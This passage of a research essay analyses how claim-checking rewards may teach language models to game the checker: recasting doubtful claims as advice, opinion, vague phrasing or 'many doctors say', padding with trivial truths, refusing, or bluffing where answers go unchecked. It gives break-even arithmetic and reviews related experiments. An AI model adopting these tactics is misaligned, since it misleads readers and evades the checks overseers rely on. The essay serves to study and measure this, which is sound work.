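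If the extractor takes the sentence, vagueness usually no longer helps. VeriScore treats inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a claim too vague to settle lowers precision as much as a false one. Of the 320 claims that people labelled, 128 (40%) were inconclusive because the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. The vague vitamin C sentence would most likely be inconclusive too, and precision would stay at 0.80, the same as with the bare claim.

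A lenient verifier could change that. Magomere and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted a claim that a man had attended the Royal College of Surgeons, although the evidence showed only that he was a Fellow. A search about vitamin C and resilience in the cold season will probably return pages from supplement sellers saying that vitamin C supports the immune system. A verifier that treats a fellowship as attendance might treat these pages as support, and the sentence would then raise precision to 0.90.

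Vagueness would be much more useful against a checker that penalised only claims the evidence contradicts. In the hand-labelled sample, such a checker would penalise 9 claims (2.8%) instead of 144 (45%). It would probably still catch the bare vitamin C claim, because published reviews contradict it, but not the vague version, which is too indefinite to contradict.

A rule that penalizes only contradicted claims would mostly avoid penalizing obscure truths, as VeriScore's rule does. But it would also let obscure inventions through, and it would reward any wording that makes a claim harder to refute. Developers use more than one kind of claim-checking reward. Luo and colleagues, for example, compare their method with training on a continuous score based on VeriScore and with training on a binary score from checks against retrieved evidence. A model could therefore learn different habits from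 two rewards based on the same extracted claims if they score the verdicts differently.

### Does opinion wording also mislead the verdict?

So far, advice and opinion seem to escape checking because the extractor never passes them to the verifier. The same wording might also cause errors in a verifier that did receive them, in which case extracting more sentences wouldn't help much.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025), which tested five language models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. Professional fact-checkers had rated the claims between 2007 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 labelled 60% of them as opinion and 40% as fact based on their wording. The five models had to call each claim true or false, or give no verdict. This is close to the verifier's job in a claim checker, except that the models got no search results and relied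 on their training.

All five did better on the claims worded as opinion.

| Model | Accuracy on claims worded as fact | Accuracy on claims worded as opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.2% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43.2% | 60.9% |

(A separate error analysis of GPT-3.5 gives slightly different figures, with errors on 41.2% of the fact-worded claims and 21.3% of the opinion-worded ones.)

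These gaps are the opposite of what we would expect if opinion wording made claims harder to judge. Saju and colleagues also found no consistent link between a claim's wording and how often the models gave no verdict. This suggests that "I feel" protects a claim mainly by keeping it from reaching the verifier.

However, the study did not really test sentences phrased with "I'd take" or "I feel". Fact-checkers had already picked out every claim as worth checking, so people had in effect done the extraction. Saju and colleagues also filtered the claims for verifiability, but this removed only those that were cut short or depended on a picture or video. The claims that GPT-3.5 labelled as opinion are often quite assertive. One is that João Doria, a former mayor of São Paulo, wouldn't have had a 60% disapproval rating in the city if he had kept his promise to stay in office.

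That example is a hypothetical, so VeriScore's instructions would probably have the extractor skip at least the part about what might have been. Yet it comes from a collection of claims that professionals chose to check. A person can decide that a speculative sentence contains enough fact to be worth checking, while an extractor with a list of excluded sentence types has much less discretion.

The result is also uncertain because the study compares different claims, never the same claim in two wordings. If more of the opinion-worded claims were false, a model that tends to answer "false" would do better on them even if it judged claims poorly. This probably doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5's result, because opinion-worded claims still had 2.7 times the odds of a correct answer in a regression that also included the claim's age, language and original rating. GPT-3.5 also assigned the wording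 labels. The researchers checked 50 of them and found 48 correct, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate above one in ten. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model given search results might show a smaller gap or none.

Saju and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on cues such as tone and plausibility than on knowledge of the facts, and they call for experiments to test this. Their result is decent evidence against the idea that opinion wording generally defeats verifiers, but it doesn't show how often an extractor would have let the same sentences through.

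The table below applies VeriScore's rules to the ten-claim answer about colds.

| Form | Step of escape | Effect on the score | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | None | Counts as unsupported | 0.80 |
| Advice ("I'd take…") | Extraction | One fewer unsupported claim | 0.89 |
| Personal opinion ("I feel…") | Extraction | One fewer unsupported claim | 0.89 |
| Unnamed experts ("Many doctors say…") | Verdict, if the verifier tests only whether doctors say it | An unsupported claim becomes a supported one | 0.90, or 0.80 if the verifier tests the content or can't confirm "many" |
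| Vagueness ("can support your resilience…") | Extraction, if the extractor finds nothing definite; otherwise only a lenient verdict | One fewer unsupported claim if skipped; no gain if inconclusive | 0.89 if skipped, 0.80 if inconclusive, 0.90 if a lenient verifier accepts it |

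## When recasting pays under the reward

Recasting a doubtful claim makes sense only if it leads to a higher reward than stating the claim outright or leaving it out. Simple arithmetic gives the claim-checking part of the reward, but the quality judge's effect is harder to determine and has to be measured in experiments.

### The break-even point

Suppose an answer already contains T extracted claims, F of them supported, and the model could add one more. Let p be the probability that the new claim is true, and assume for now that the checker supports every true claim and no false one. Stating the claim adds one to the number of extracted claims and, on average, p to the number of supported ones. Recasting it so that extraction misses it changes neither number. The precision term that Chen and colleagues use is F/(T+1), so the two options earn

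stated: (F + p)/(T + 2)

recast: F/(T + 1)

Multiplying both by T + 2 turns the comparison into F + p against F + F/(T + 1). Stating the claim therefore earns more only if

p > F/(T + 1)

The right-hand side is the answer's current precision term. A new claim raises that term only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above the average.

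With F = 8 and T = 10, the break-even probability is 8/11, or about 0.73. A model that is 70% sure of a claim would therefore score higher by recasting it, even though many readers would want to know something that is 70% likely to be true. The gain from recasting one claim is small (at p = 0.5, the stated version scores 0.708 and the recast version 0.727), but a long answer can contain a dozen such claims.

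The assumption about the checker is generous, because VeriScore often fails to find support for obscure but true claims. If a model is 90% sure of a detail, and the search confirms such details only 60% of the time when they are true, the chance of support is 54%. The model then gains by recasting a claim that is very probably correct.

The break-even point also rises as a model improves. Across six benchmarks, the answers that Chen and colleagues evaluated averaged 23.5 supported and 22.1 unsupported claims before training, and 29.0 supported and 10.8 unsupported after. If we treat each pair of averages as a single answer, the break-even point rises from 0.50 to 0.71. A claim with a 60% chance of support would have been worth stating at the start of training but worth hiding by the end.

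Luo and colleagues deliberately apply a similar cutoff. They label a reasoning step unreliable if too few of its claims have support, then have GPT-5 rewrite the answer to suppress or weaken anything that depends on that step. The developer chooses this cutoff, but nobody chooses the one in the two-part reward, which varies from answer to answer.

The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, but to gain reward it has to recast mainly doubtful claims. If it recast claims at random, their average chance of support would be F/T, or 0.80 in the example. That is above the break-even point, so the model would lose reward.

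The detail bonus makes stating claims slightly more attractive. With λ = 0.1 and a natural logarithm, going from eight supported claims to nine adds 0.1 × ln(10/9), or about 0.011, which lowers the break-even point from 0.73 to about 0.65. With λ = 0.01, the other value Chen and colleagues tried, the break-even point is about 0.72.

Adding "many doctors say" to a claim needs a separate calculation, because the checker may extract the sentence and mark it supported. If it does so with probability q, the attributed version scores (F + q)/(T + 2) on the precision term. This beats the bare claim when q is greater than p, and beats leaving the claim out when q is greater than 0.73. So if the checker nearly always accepts such sentences, attribution raises the reward for almost any claim that isn't certain.

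### Adding the quality judge

The quality judge adds μ to the reward if it prefers the answer to a reference answer. Let d be the change in the probability of winning that comparison when the model recasts the claim instead of stating it. Without the detail bonus, stating the claim now pays only if

p > F/(T + 1) + μ × d × (T + 2)

The size of d here is only illustrative. If recasting raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, to the expected reward. One claim in a ten-claim answer is worth only about 0.08, so this addition moves the break-even point a long way.

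| Reward, with F = 8 and T = 10 | Stating pays only if p is above |
|---|---|
| Precision term alone | 0.73 |
| With detail bonus, λ = 0.1 | 0.65 |
| With judge, μ = 0.1, recast version wins 20 points more often | 0.97 |
| With judge, μ = 0.1, recast version wins 20 points less often | 0.49 |

The judge's preference matters more in longer answers, where each claim is a smaller share of the total. In an answer that matches the trained model's averages, with about 40 claims, a 7-point preference for the recast version would make recasting pay even for a claim that is certain to pass. If the judge instead preferred the plain version by 17 points, stating a claim that is certain to fail would earn more than recasting it. A single "I'd take" among 40 claims probably wouldn't shift the judge's preference that much, but repeated use throughout the answer might.

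All of this compares recasting a claim with stating it, but the model could also delete it. Unless the checker marks an attribution as supported, deletion earns the same claim-checking score as recasting, so recasting earns more reward only if the judge scores the answer higher with the extra sentence.

It isn't obvious that the judge would prefer an answer that keeps the sentence. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites earlier research in which language-model judges preferred longer answers of similar quality, which would favour keeping it. But in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite bias in several recent reward models. They compared correct solutions to school math problems, averaging 171 words, with padded versions averaging 477 words. These models were less likely to rank the padded version above a wrong answer than they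 were the original. Chen and colleagues also instruct the judge in their reward to ignore length. I suspect relevance matters more than length for a single sentence, and "I'd take vitamin C daily" is at least a direct reply to someone asking how to avoid colds.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Precision gives partial credit to an answer with some unsupported claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), which scores the whole answer 0 if a verifier finds any contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 1 otherwise.

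Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the documents. An answer with ten such claims passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and an answer with eight passes with probability 0.66. Recasting two fairly safe claims so that the verifier can't check them therefore raises the expected reward by about 0.06.

Under this reward, adding a claim breaks even only if the claim is certain to pass. Otherwise it lowers the whole answer's chance of passing, so the reward itself never favours saying more. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps content in the answers, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues set it too low, the model wrote answers too short to be useful. A quality judge with μ = 0.1 wouldn't help much. If nine other claims each had a 95% chance of passing, a 20-point preference for the version that states the claim would offset only about a 3% risk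 of contradiction.

Recasting may not work against Binary RAR, because it has no extraction step to evade. The verifier reads the entire answer, including a sentence like "I'd take vitamin C daily to stay clear of colds," alongside eight retrieved passages. A careful verifier could identify the factual claim implied by that sentence and compare it with the trials.

However, some recast claims can still pass under the exact rule. The paper's abstract describes a reward of 1 only for output that is entirely correct, but the verifier's instructions reserve 0 for a clear factual contradiction. They allow information that the documents don't mention, so vague wording such as "can support your resilience" should pass easily. The instructions also treat a wrongly cited source as an error, but "many doctors" doesn't identify a source that could be wrongly cited.

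Recasting a claim raises the expected reward if it makes a penalty less likely, even if it doesn't rule one out. Deleting the claim or admitting ignorance makes a penalty less likely still, and Binary RAR also scores an admission of ignorance as 1. Without a quality judge to reward the extra sentence, recasting would persist only because it is closer than deletion to what the starting model would have written.

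### How judges score hedged and attributed text

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, the best-known test of how wording affects judges. It takes answers that people have already marked right or wrong and adds common phrases of certainty ("very confidently") or uncertainty ("I'm not sure") without changing the content. GPT-4o inserted the phrases, and human annotators checked the results. Five language models then judged 2,000 single answers, each against a reference answer, and 823 pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

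In the pairs, every judge picked the right answer less often when it was hedged and the wrong one was not.

| Judge | Picks the right answer, both plain | Picks the right answer, only the right one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The weakest judge in the table is the most relevant here, since Chen and colleagues use its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as their quality judge. Larger judges were generally steadier, but not on every task. When GPT-4o graded single answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the correct ones in plain form and 73.7% once they were hedged. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of them when hedged than when plain. Phrases of certainty also lowered most judges' accuracy, though less than phrases of doubt did.

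Another comparison is closer to the quality judge's job, because either, both or neither of the answers could be correct. Llama-3-70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers reduced that to 22.8%. If recasting one claim lost that many comparisons, the break-even point in the ten-claim example would drop from 0.73 to about 0.30, and only quite unlikely claims would be worth recasting. Recasting one sentence in a long answer would surely have a smaller effect, but the result gives an idea of how large the penalty for hedging can be.

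Newer reward models still have this bias. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers and scored them with five reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. When the correct answer carried the hedge, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it, the opposite of what an honest writer should be taught. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models evaluating simulated job interviews scored hedged answers 2.610 on average and confident ones 3.276.

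People seem to mind hedging less. Nine annotators graded EMBER answers with 87.3% accuracy when the answers were plain and 87.0% when they were hedged, though they were grading correctness and had a reference answer in front of them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that in datasets where people had chosen the better of two texts, they chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text. A reward model trained on these datasets favored plain text much more strongly, giving plain openings such as "The answer is" an average score of 4.03 and hedged openings such as "I think it's" an average of −1.86.

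On this evidence, a quality judge would usually reduce what a model gains by recasting claims. But nearly all of the evidence concerns expressions of doubt, which often work as honest hedges. In another experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, 25 people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply. They were willing to rely on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and after hedged openings they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Judges may therefore be penalizing the kind of wording that harms readers least.

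Of the four vitamin C sentences, the "I feel" version is closest to what these studies tested. "I'd take vitamin C daily" expresses no doubt, and none of the studies tested anything like it. The evidence on attribution is even weaker. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* mentions an "authority bias", in which judges favour answers with specific details such as citations of authoritative sources. "Many doctors say" might benefit from this bias, or it might be too vague to trigger it. If judges penalise doubt but not advice or attribution, training would tend to discourage the wording that readers are most likely to discount, but not the more persuasive alternatives.

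Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from direct answers, and removing it. This lowers the penalty for honest hedges, which is clearly desirable, but it would probably also lower the penalty for recasting a factual claim with "I feel".

### Will training find this route?

The argument that a two-part reward will teach a model to recast has four premises.

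1. The starting model already produces framed claims now and then, so training has something to reinforce.
2. Extraction misses enough of them to raise the claim-checking score.
3. The quality judge doesn't cancel the gain.
4. No easier shortcut earns as much.

If all four hold, recasting should become more common during training. Each is open to objection.

**The model may rarely use such wording.** In *Relying on the Unreliable*, only 5% of answers from models available in 2023 contained any marker of certainty or uncertainty unless the prompt encouraged it. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Ulmer and colleagues in which models still hedged little, favouring helpfulness and decisiveness. But training can still reinforce such wording from a low starting rate. A run like Chen and colleagues' samples nearly 16,000 answers, and 5% of those would be almost 800. Chen,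 Asai and colleagues likewise rely on the starting model's ability to express uncertainty, which their reward then makes more common. These figures also leave out advice, which chatbots give freely. A harder requirement is that the model recast the doubtful claims in particular, since recasting at random loses reward.

**The extractor may catch the claim anyway, depending heavily on the wording.** For their own experiments with a VeriScore reward, Chen, Asai and colleagues instruct the extractor to pull out the factual content of phrases such as "may be" and "might be", but to exclude opinions, suggestions and advice. "Vitamin C might prevent colds" would probably go to the verifier, and "I'd take vitamin C" probably wouldn't. Occasional catches don't change the break-even point on the precision term, because a caught sentence scores like the bare claim. But they shrink the gain from recasting,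 so a judge's preference for the stated version can more easily outweigh it. If the extractor catches half of all recast claims and the judge prefers the stated version by 20 points, the break-even point falls from 0.49 to about 0.25.

**The judge may penalize the framing.** This objection is strong for words of doubt, and a model trained against a judge like Llama-3-8B might well learn to avoid "I feel". The objection is mostly untested for advice and attribution. The judge is also unlikely to penalize the false content. In an example from Chen, Asai and colleagues, correcting a factual error in an answer raised a general quality judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

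**Models may learn to delete or pad instead of recasting.** This is probably the most serious objection. Deleting a doubtful claim takes no skill with wording and earns the same claim-checking score as recasting it. Padding an answer with safe truths doesn't even require the model to know which claims are doubtful. In an answer with eight supported claims out of ten, recasting one of the two unsupported claims raises the precision term from 0.73 to 0.80, and so does adding four safe truths. Chen and colleagues saw models take both shortcuts. But recasting can spread alongside deletion and padding without being the best of the three, because GRPO reinforces any answer that scores above its group's average. Recasting gains an edge over the other two when the judge penalizes thin answers and irrelevant facts but not confident advice.

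## What trained models have been found to do

Only training runs can show whether recasting spreads in this way. Nobody appears to have published a run that tracked claims moving into advice, opinion or attribution under a two-part reward, although a developer could have measured this privately. In published experiments on related behaviour, some models hedged, some padded their answers or cut them short, and some learned to give whichever answer went unchecked.

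### Hedging in image captions

The closest evidence comes from training a model to describe pictures. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that takes images and text, to write better captions of a few hundred words. The reward works much like a claim checker's score. A judge model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lists the details on which the new caption and a reference caption differ, then checks the image to decide which caption is right about each one. In the main version, the reward is higher when the new caption has fewer or milder errors than the reference.

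The researchers regard hedging as a common way to cheat such a reward. If a chair is plainly red, a caption that calls it "red or orange" is hard to mark wrong. They therefore instruct the judge to count such phrases as errors when the image settles the matter and to accept them when it doesn't. They also multiply the finished reward by

exp(−0.1 × excess hedges)

Software counts hedges from a fixed list, which includes "possibly", "seems", "around", "hard to tell" and choices between two colours, numbers or objects. A caption can have one hedge per 90 words without penalty. A 180-word caption with five hedges is three over the limit and keeps about 74% of its reward.

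To test this penalty, the researchers trained another model without it. That model's captions had 1.75 hedges per 100 words, compared with 0.89 with the penalty. The judge had the same instructions about hedging in both runs, so the instructions alone evidently didn't reduce hedging to the lower rate.

The comparison doesn't show whether the reward taught the model to hedge, because it has no figure for the model before reinforcement learning. If the starting model already hedged 1.75 times per 100 words, the penalty removed hedging that was already there. If it hedged less than that, training without the penalty made hedging more common, which is the kind of change that recasting claims would involve.

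The error counts weakly suggest that the extra hedges weren't hiding many false details. If they had been, removing them should have led to more visible errors or more omissions. On 160 images with human-written captions, the model trained without the penalty averaged 1.60 false details and 0.76 omissions per caption. With the penalty, false details fell slightly to 1.52 and omissions barely rose, to 0.80. But this is a single pair of runs, and the instructions for counting errors on these images didn't specify how to treat a hedged detail.

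A captioning model is given the image, so "possibly red" is evasive when the chair is plainly red. But a chatbot asked how many people visit Bellevue's emergency department may not know, so "possibly" could be an honest hedge. The list also covers only words of doubt, approximations and alternatives. It would catch "vitamin C possibly prevents colds" but not "I'd take vitamin C daily" or "many doctors say".

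The researchers acknowledge that a model could learn hedges that aren't on their list. Their severity scale might also let a model reduce its penalty by wording a false claim more like a personal opinion. The judge's instructions classify a false claim as a major error and a faulty "subjective interpretation" as a minor one, with default weights of 1.6 and 1. If a caption wrongly states that a photograph shows early evening, rewording this as "the scene has an early-evening feel" could reduce the penalty by more than a third, provided the judge treated it as a subjective interpretation. The experiments didn't measure whether captions changed in this way.

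In two comparison runs, the judge gave each caption a single score out of ten, again with instructions to penalize strategic hedging. False details fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more. On a separate captioning test, the score for counting objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 in the run where the judge saw no reference caption. This supports the objection that deletion is an easier shortcut than rewording, at least when the judge has been told to look for hedges.

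### Padding under a claim-checking reward

Chen and colleagues studied long text answers by training the same small Llama model with five versions of their reward. They measured precision with VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model. A win rate below 50% means GPT-4o usually preferred the untrained model. The figures are averages over six sets of questions.

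| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail bonus (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

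The model with the highest precision gave the least helpful answers. Chen and colleagues found that it padded its answers with general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the quality judge to the precision term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. A large bonus for detail brought the padding back even with the judge in place.

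The answer about Leon Wildes, from the early experiments, shows that padding can begin with a remark that seems candid. The model's remark that details of his work weren't readily available is a false claim about the public record, not an honest hedge about the model's own ignorance. Wildes is well known for defending John Lennon against deportation. A claim checker might well skip such a vague remark, but a reader could conclude from it that Wildes did nothing notable. The remark comes close to recasting by vagueness, though one answer isn't enough to show a trend.

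Recasting a doubtful claim beats deleting it mainly when a judge favours keeping the sentence. The checker extracted about 40 claims per answer from both the model trained on precision alone and the one trained with the judge, and about ten or eleven of those were unsupported in each case. The totals in the table don't show whether the judge encouraged recasting, because they would look the same if one model had deleted its doubtful claims and the other had recast them.

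With the quality judge, training removed about 11 unsupported claims per answer and added only 5.5 supported ones. These counts don't show what happened to the claims that disappeared. The model may have corrected some, dropped others and recast the rest as opinion or unverifiable statements. Answers grew longer early in the reinforcement learning and then levelled off, so the model wasn't just saying less. But a longer answer can contain more true claims, more text that makes no checkable claim, or both.

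Chen and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting to the checker by using one language model to extract and verify claims during training and VeriScore's own models for the final evaluation. This helps if the trained model has learned the quirks of a particular extractor, but not if it recasts factual claims as advice or opinion, because both extractors are meant to leave those out. A recast claim could therefore be missed in both training and evaluation. The study had no human fact-checking, which might have caught such claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that training could fit a model to the quirks of VeriScore as a whole.

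Another of their experiments limited deletion more directly. They built about 3,700 pairs of answers that differed in precision but were within roughly 10% of each other in length, and trained the model to prefer the more precise answer in each pair. They matched the lengths because the more factual answers tended to be shorter, and the model would otherwise have learned to write less. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate fell to 37.8%. When lengths are equal, an answer can't gain much precision by leaving things out, but it can still gain by replacing an unsupported claim with a safe fact or with a sentence that the extractor skips. The scores don't show which of these made the preferred answers more precise.

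### Paying for padding and learning to pad

Researchers knew that padding could raise scores from claim checkers before anyone used the checkers to reward a model throughout training. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays in a football league. They also trained a version that repeated easy facts in new words. On FActScore, the earlier claim checker, the original model's ordinary biographies scored 54.0%, the obvious ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, scored 82.2% by stating the obvious.

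Jiang and colleagues also showed that padding can hide falsehoods. They took ordinary biographies, made about half of the supported facts false, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough added sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. Their remedy, Core, counts only informative claims that don't repeat one another, which cut the Mistral model's scores to 36.2% for obvious biographies and 21.9% for repetitive ones. Core selects from claims that the checker has already extracted, so it can't recover a claim that the checker missed because it was rephrased as an opinion or an unverifiable statement.

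These models padded because Jiang and colleagues had fine-tuned them on examples of padding. The experiment showed that padding raises the score, and Chen and colleagues later showed that a model can learn to pad when the score is its reward. VeriScore's instructions and the break-even argument suggest that recasting could raise scores too, but no experiment has shown a model learning to do it.

The difference between a reward that favors a behavior and a model that has learned it also matters in the later comparison by Amatya and colleagues. They retrained a Llama model with the reward that Chen and colleagues had designed and found true but irrelevant filler claims in 36% of its biographies. That was the bottom of the range for methods that answered at length, which produced filler in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, or about 36% to 46%. So although the average reward rose with the number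 of filler claims in an answer, the filler is not clear evidence that the model learned to exploit the reward. The same caution would apply to recast claims found in a trained model's answers.

The retrained model is also a weak test of the original method because Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small set of added weights. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the reward stayed flat. Since the model barely learned to raise its reward, it probably didn't learn a subtle way to do so either.

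To check VeriScore itself, two of the researchers labelled 300 extracted claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A model that learned to recast the claims VeriScore tends to reject would therefore remove many true claims from the checked part of its answers, along with the false ones.

### Short answers and refusals

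Amatya and colleagues also found rewards that favoured saying almost nothing. FAITH, one of the five methods they retrained, is meant to align a model's answers with its knowledge. It uses short questions with known answers and rewards any reply that appears inside the correct answer, so a single word is often enough. When they asked the retrained model for biographies, it wrote about one sentence for each. The checker extracted 0.6 claims per answer on average and found support for 0.4. This gave the model the highest precision in the comparison, 37.4%, and by far the lowest F1@K.

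On a set of general fact-seeking requests, the checker usually extracted no claims from the same model's replies. The model's precision was 10.1% when Amatya and colleagues counted replies without claims as zero and 78.1% when they left them out. The same choice would arise for an answer that recast all of its claims. The reward that Chen and colleagues use gives such an answer 0 for precision, so a model can gain by recasting some of its claims but not all of them. *ClaimDiff-RL* similarly gives a new caption a neutral reward if the judge finds no differences between two captions, because the maximum reward would favour short or noncommittal captions.

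KnowRL, another method in the comparison, gives a reward of 2 for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, plus some smaller terms. Based on these three rewards alone, declining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the model's chance of being right is below two thirds. In several of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the model collapsed into refusing when they used the learning rate in the released code or skipped a preliminary round of fine-tuning. A refusal doesn't mislead readers the way a rephrased claim does, but the training pressure is similar, because a risky answer has a lower expected reward than one that can't be marked wrong.

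### When the reward pays for an unchecked answer

A model that says a short Python function has a bug can give an input on which the function fails, which software can test, but no set of tests can fully confirm a claim that the function is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) use this asymmetry in *Honesty Is a Race* to study when reinforcement learning teaches a model to bluff.

Their reward pays an amount b whenever the model says "correct", without any check. It pays r for a bug report with a working counterexample and nothing for one that fails. Half of the functions have bugs, and on those "correct" is a bluff that always pays. Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work. Reporting a bug then earns p × r on average and bluffing earns b, so honesty should survive if

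p × r / b > 1

One of their two code models had p = 0.735 before this training. If both answers received the same reward, the ratio would be 0.735 and bluffing would get more reward on average. The reward for a working counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for the unchecked answer to make honesty worthwhile. This resembles the break-even point for stating a claim, since in both cases the model chooses between a reward that depends on passing a check and one that doesn't.

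Most of the experiments used logic puzzles, which are easier to control. The model gets some facts and rules and must say whether a statement follows from them. It earns b for answering "it follows", even without a valid proof, but earns r for "it doesn't follow" only if it also gives a complete list of everything that does. Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of puzzles with no valid proof on which the model said there was none. They tested the prediction in seven conditions, covering the puzzles, the two code models and school math, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended with honesty at 20% or lower.

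When the ratio was below 1, the outcome depended on how fast the model improved. On the easier puzzles, every run at a ratio of 0.80 collapsed. At 0.95, all four runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. They recovered because practice raised p from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before bluffs crowded out the honest attempts.

A control experiment supports this explanation. Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so improving no longer increased the reward. They compared nine pairs of runs below the threshold, each with one checked run and one lottery run. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs stayed honest and two ended in between.

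A model that is unsure of facts may be less likely to win such a race. Practice can improve its proofs and counterexamples, but without a search engine it can't work out how many patients visited Bellevue last year. It could learn which of its claims tend to be wrong, which would help. But b stays fixed in these experiments, whereas the break-even point under a precision reward rises as the model improves.

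In runs slightly above the threshold, the model often bluffed more before it began to bluff less. "Correct" is the right answer for half of the functions, and as the model learned to say it for those, it also began to say it for functions with bugs. At a ratio of 1.25, the code models' honest reports fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Similarly, if a quality judge rewards good advice where it belongs, a model might start to phrase doubtful claims as advice, even before the claim checker gives it a reason to. None of the experiments tested this.

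Rewarding the honest answer far more heavily taught the two code models to report bugs that weren't there. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of the correct functions correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. Bottman and Oblomkov got better results when they trained on the puzzles with a large reward first and lowered it once p had risen.

The school math runs show that training can make even "I don't know" misleading. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", with a penalty for a wrong answer. The starting model got about 70% of the problems right. In both runs where the penalty was roughly nine times the reward for a right answer, the model ended up saying "I don't know" on at least 80% of problems. A reader would probably take those replies for honest hedges, but they greatly understated what the model could do before training.

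Bottman and Oblomkov also found some evidence that the puzzle models still distinguished true from false after they began to bluff. Before training, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and they later applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. Given one puzzle with a valid proof and one without, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time. But the activations had shifted, so with its original cutoff the probe classified 55% to 98% of the puzzles without a proof as having one, much as the models' own answers now did. If the same is true of factual claims, a model could still distinguish doubtful claims from safe ones while it learned to word them differently.

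These models are small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each run lasted at most 200 steps. A more important limit is that the model never had to discover the unchecked option, because the task offered it as one of two standard answers. The model was also rewarded directly for choosing that option, whereas a recast claim gets no reward from the claim checker and can raise the score only by being left out of the count or by improving the judge's rating. The experiments are good evidence that training will push a model toward an unchecked reward when the choice is this clear. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model would come up with a phrasing like "I'd take vitamin C daily" on its own.

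### Training on human approval

A recast claim also has to get past the quality judge, and the best-known evidence that training can exploit a lenient judge comes from a study of human raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval made models better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right, but no better at the tasks.

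Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this result, attributing much of it to bugs in the original training setup. When they corrected the bugs in one of the experiments, they no longer found the effect. The claim that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead is therefore much less secure than it first looked.

Even the original result would apply only loosely to the reward that Chen and colleagues designed. The human raters were trying to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model had to persuade them that its answer was right. The judge in Chen and colleagues' design has instructions not to verify facts, so false advice only has to make the answer look more helpful.

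## How to detect and measure the shift

Nobody has published a count of the claims that a model phrases as opinion, advice or other unverifiable statements before and after training, though anyone with the saved answers could make one. The training score can't replace that count, because rephrasing a false claim as advice raises precision exactly as much as deleting it. A second claim checker doesn't help either if it also skips advice and opinion, so the measurement has to include the text that the checkers skip.

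### Counting the claims inside frames

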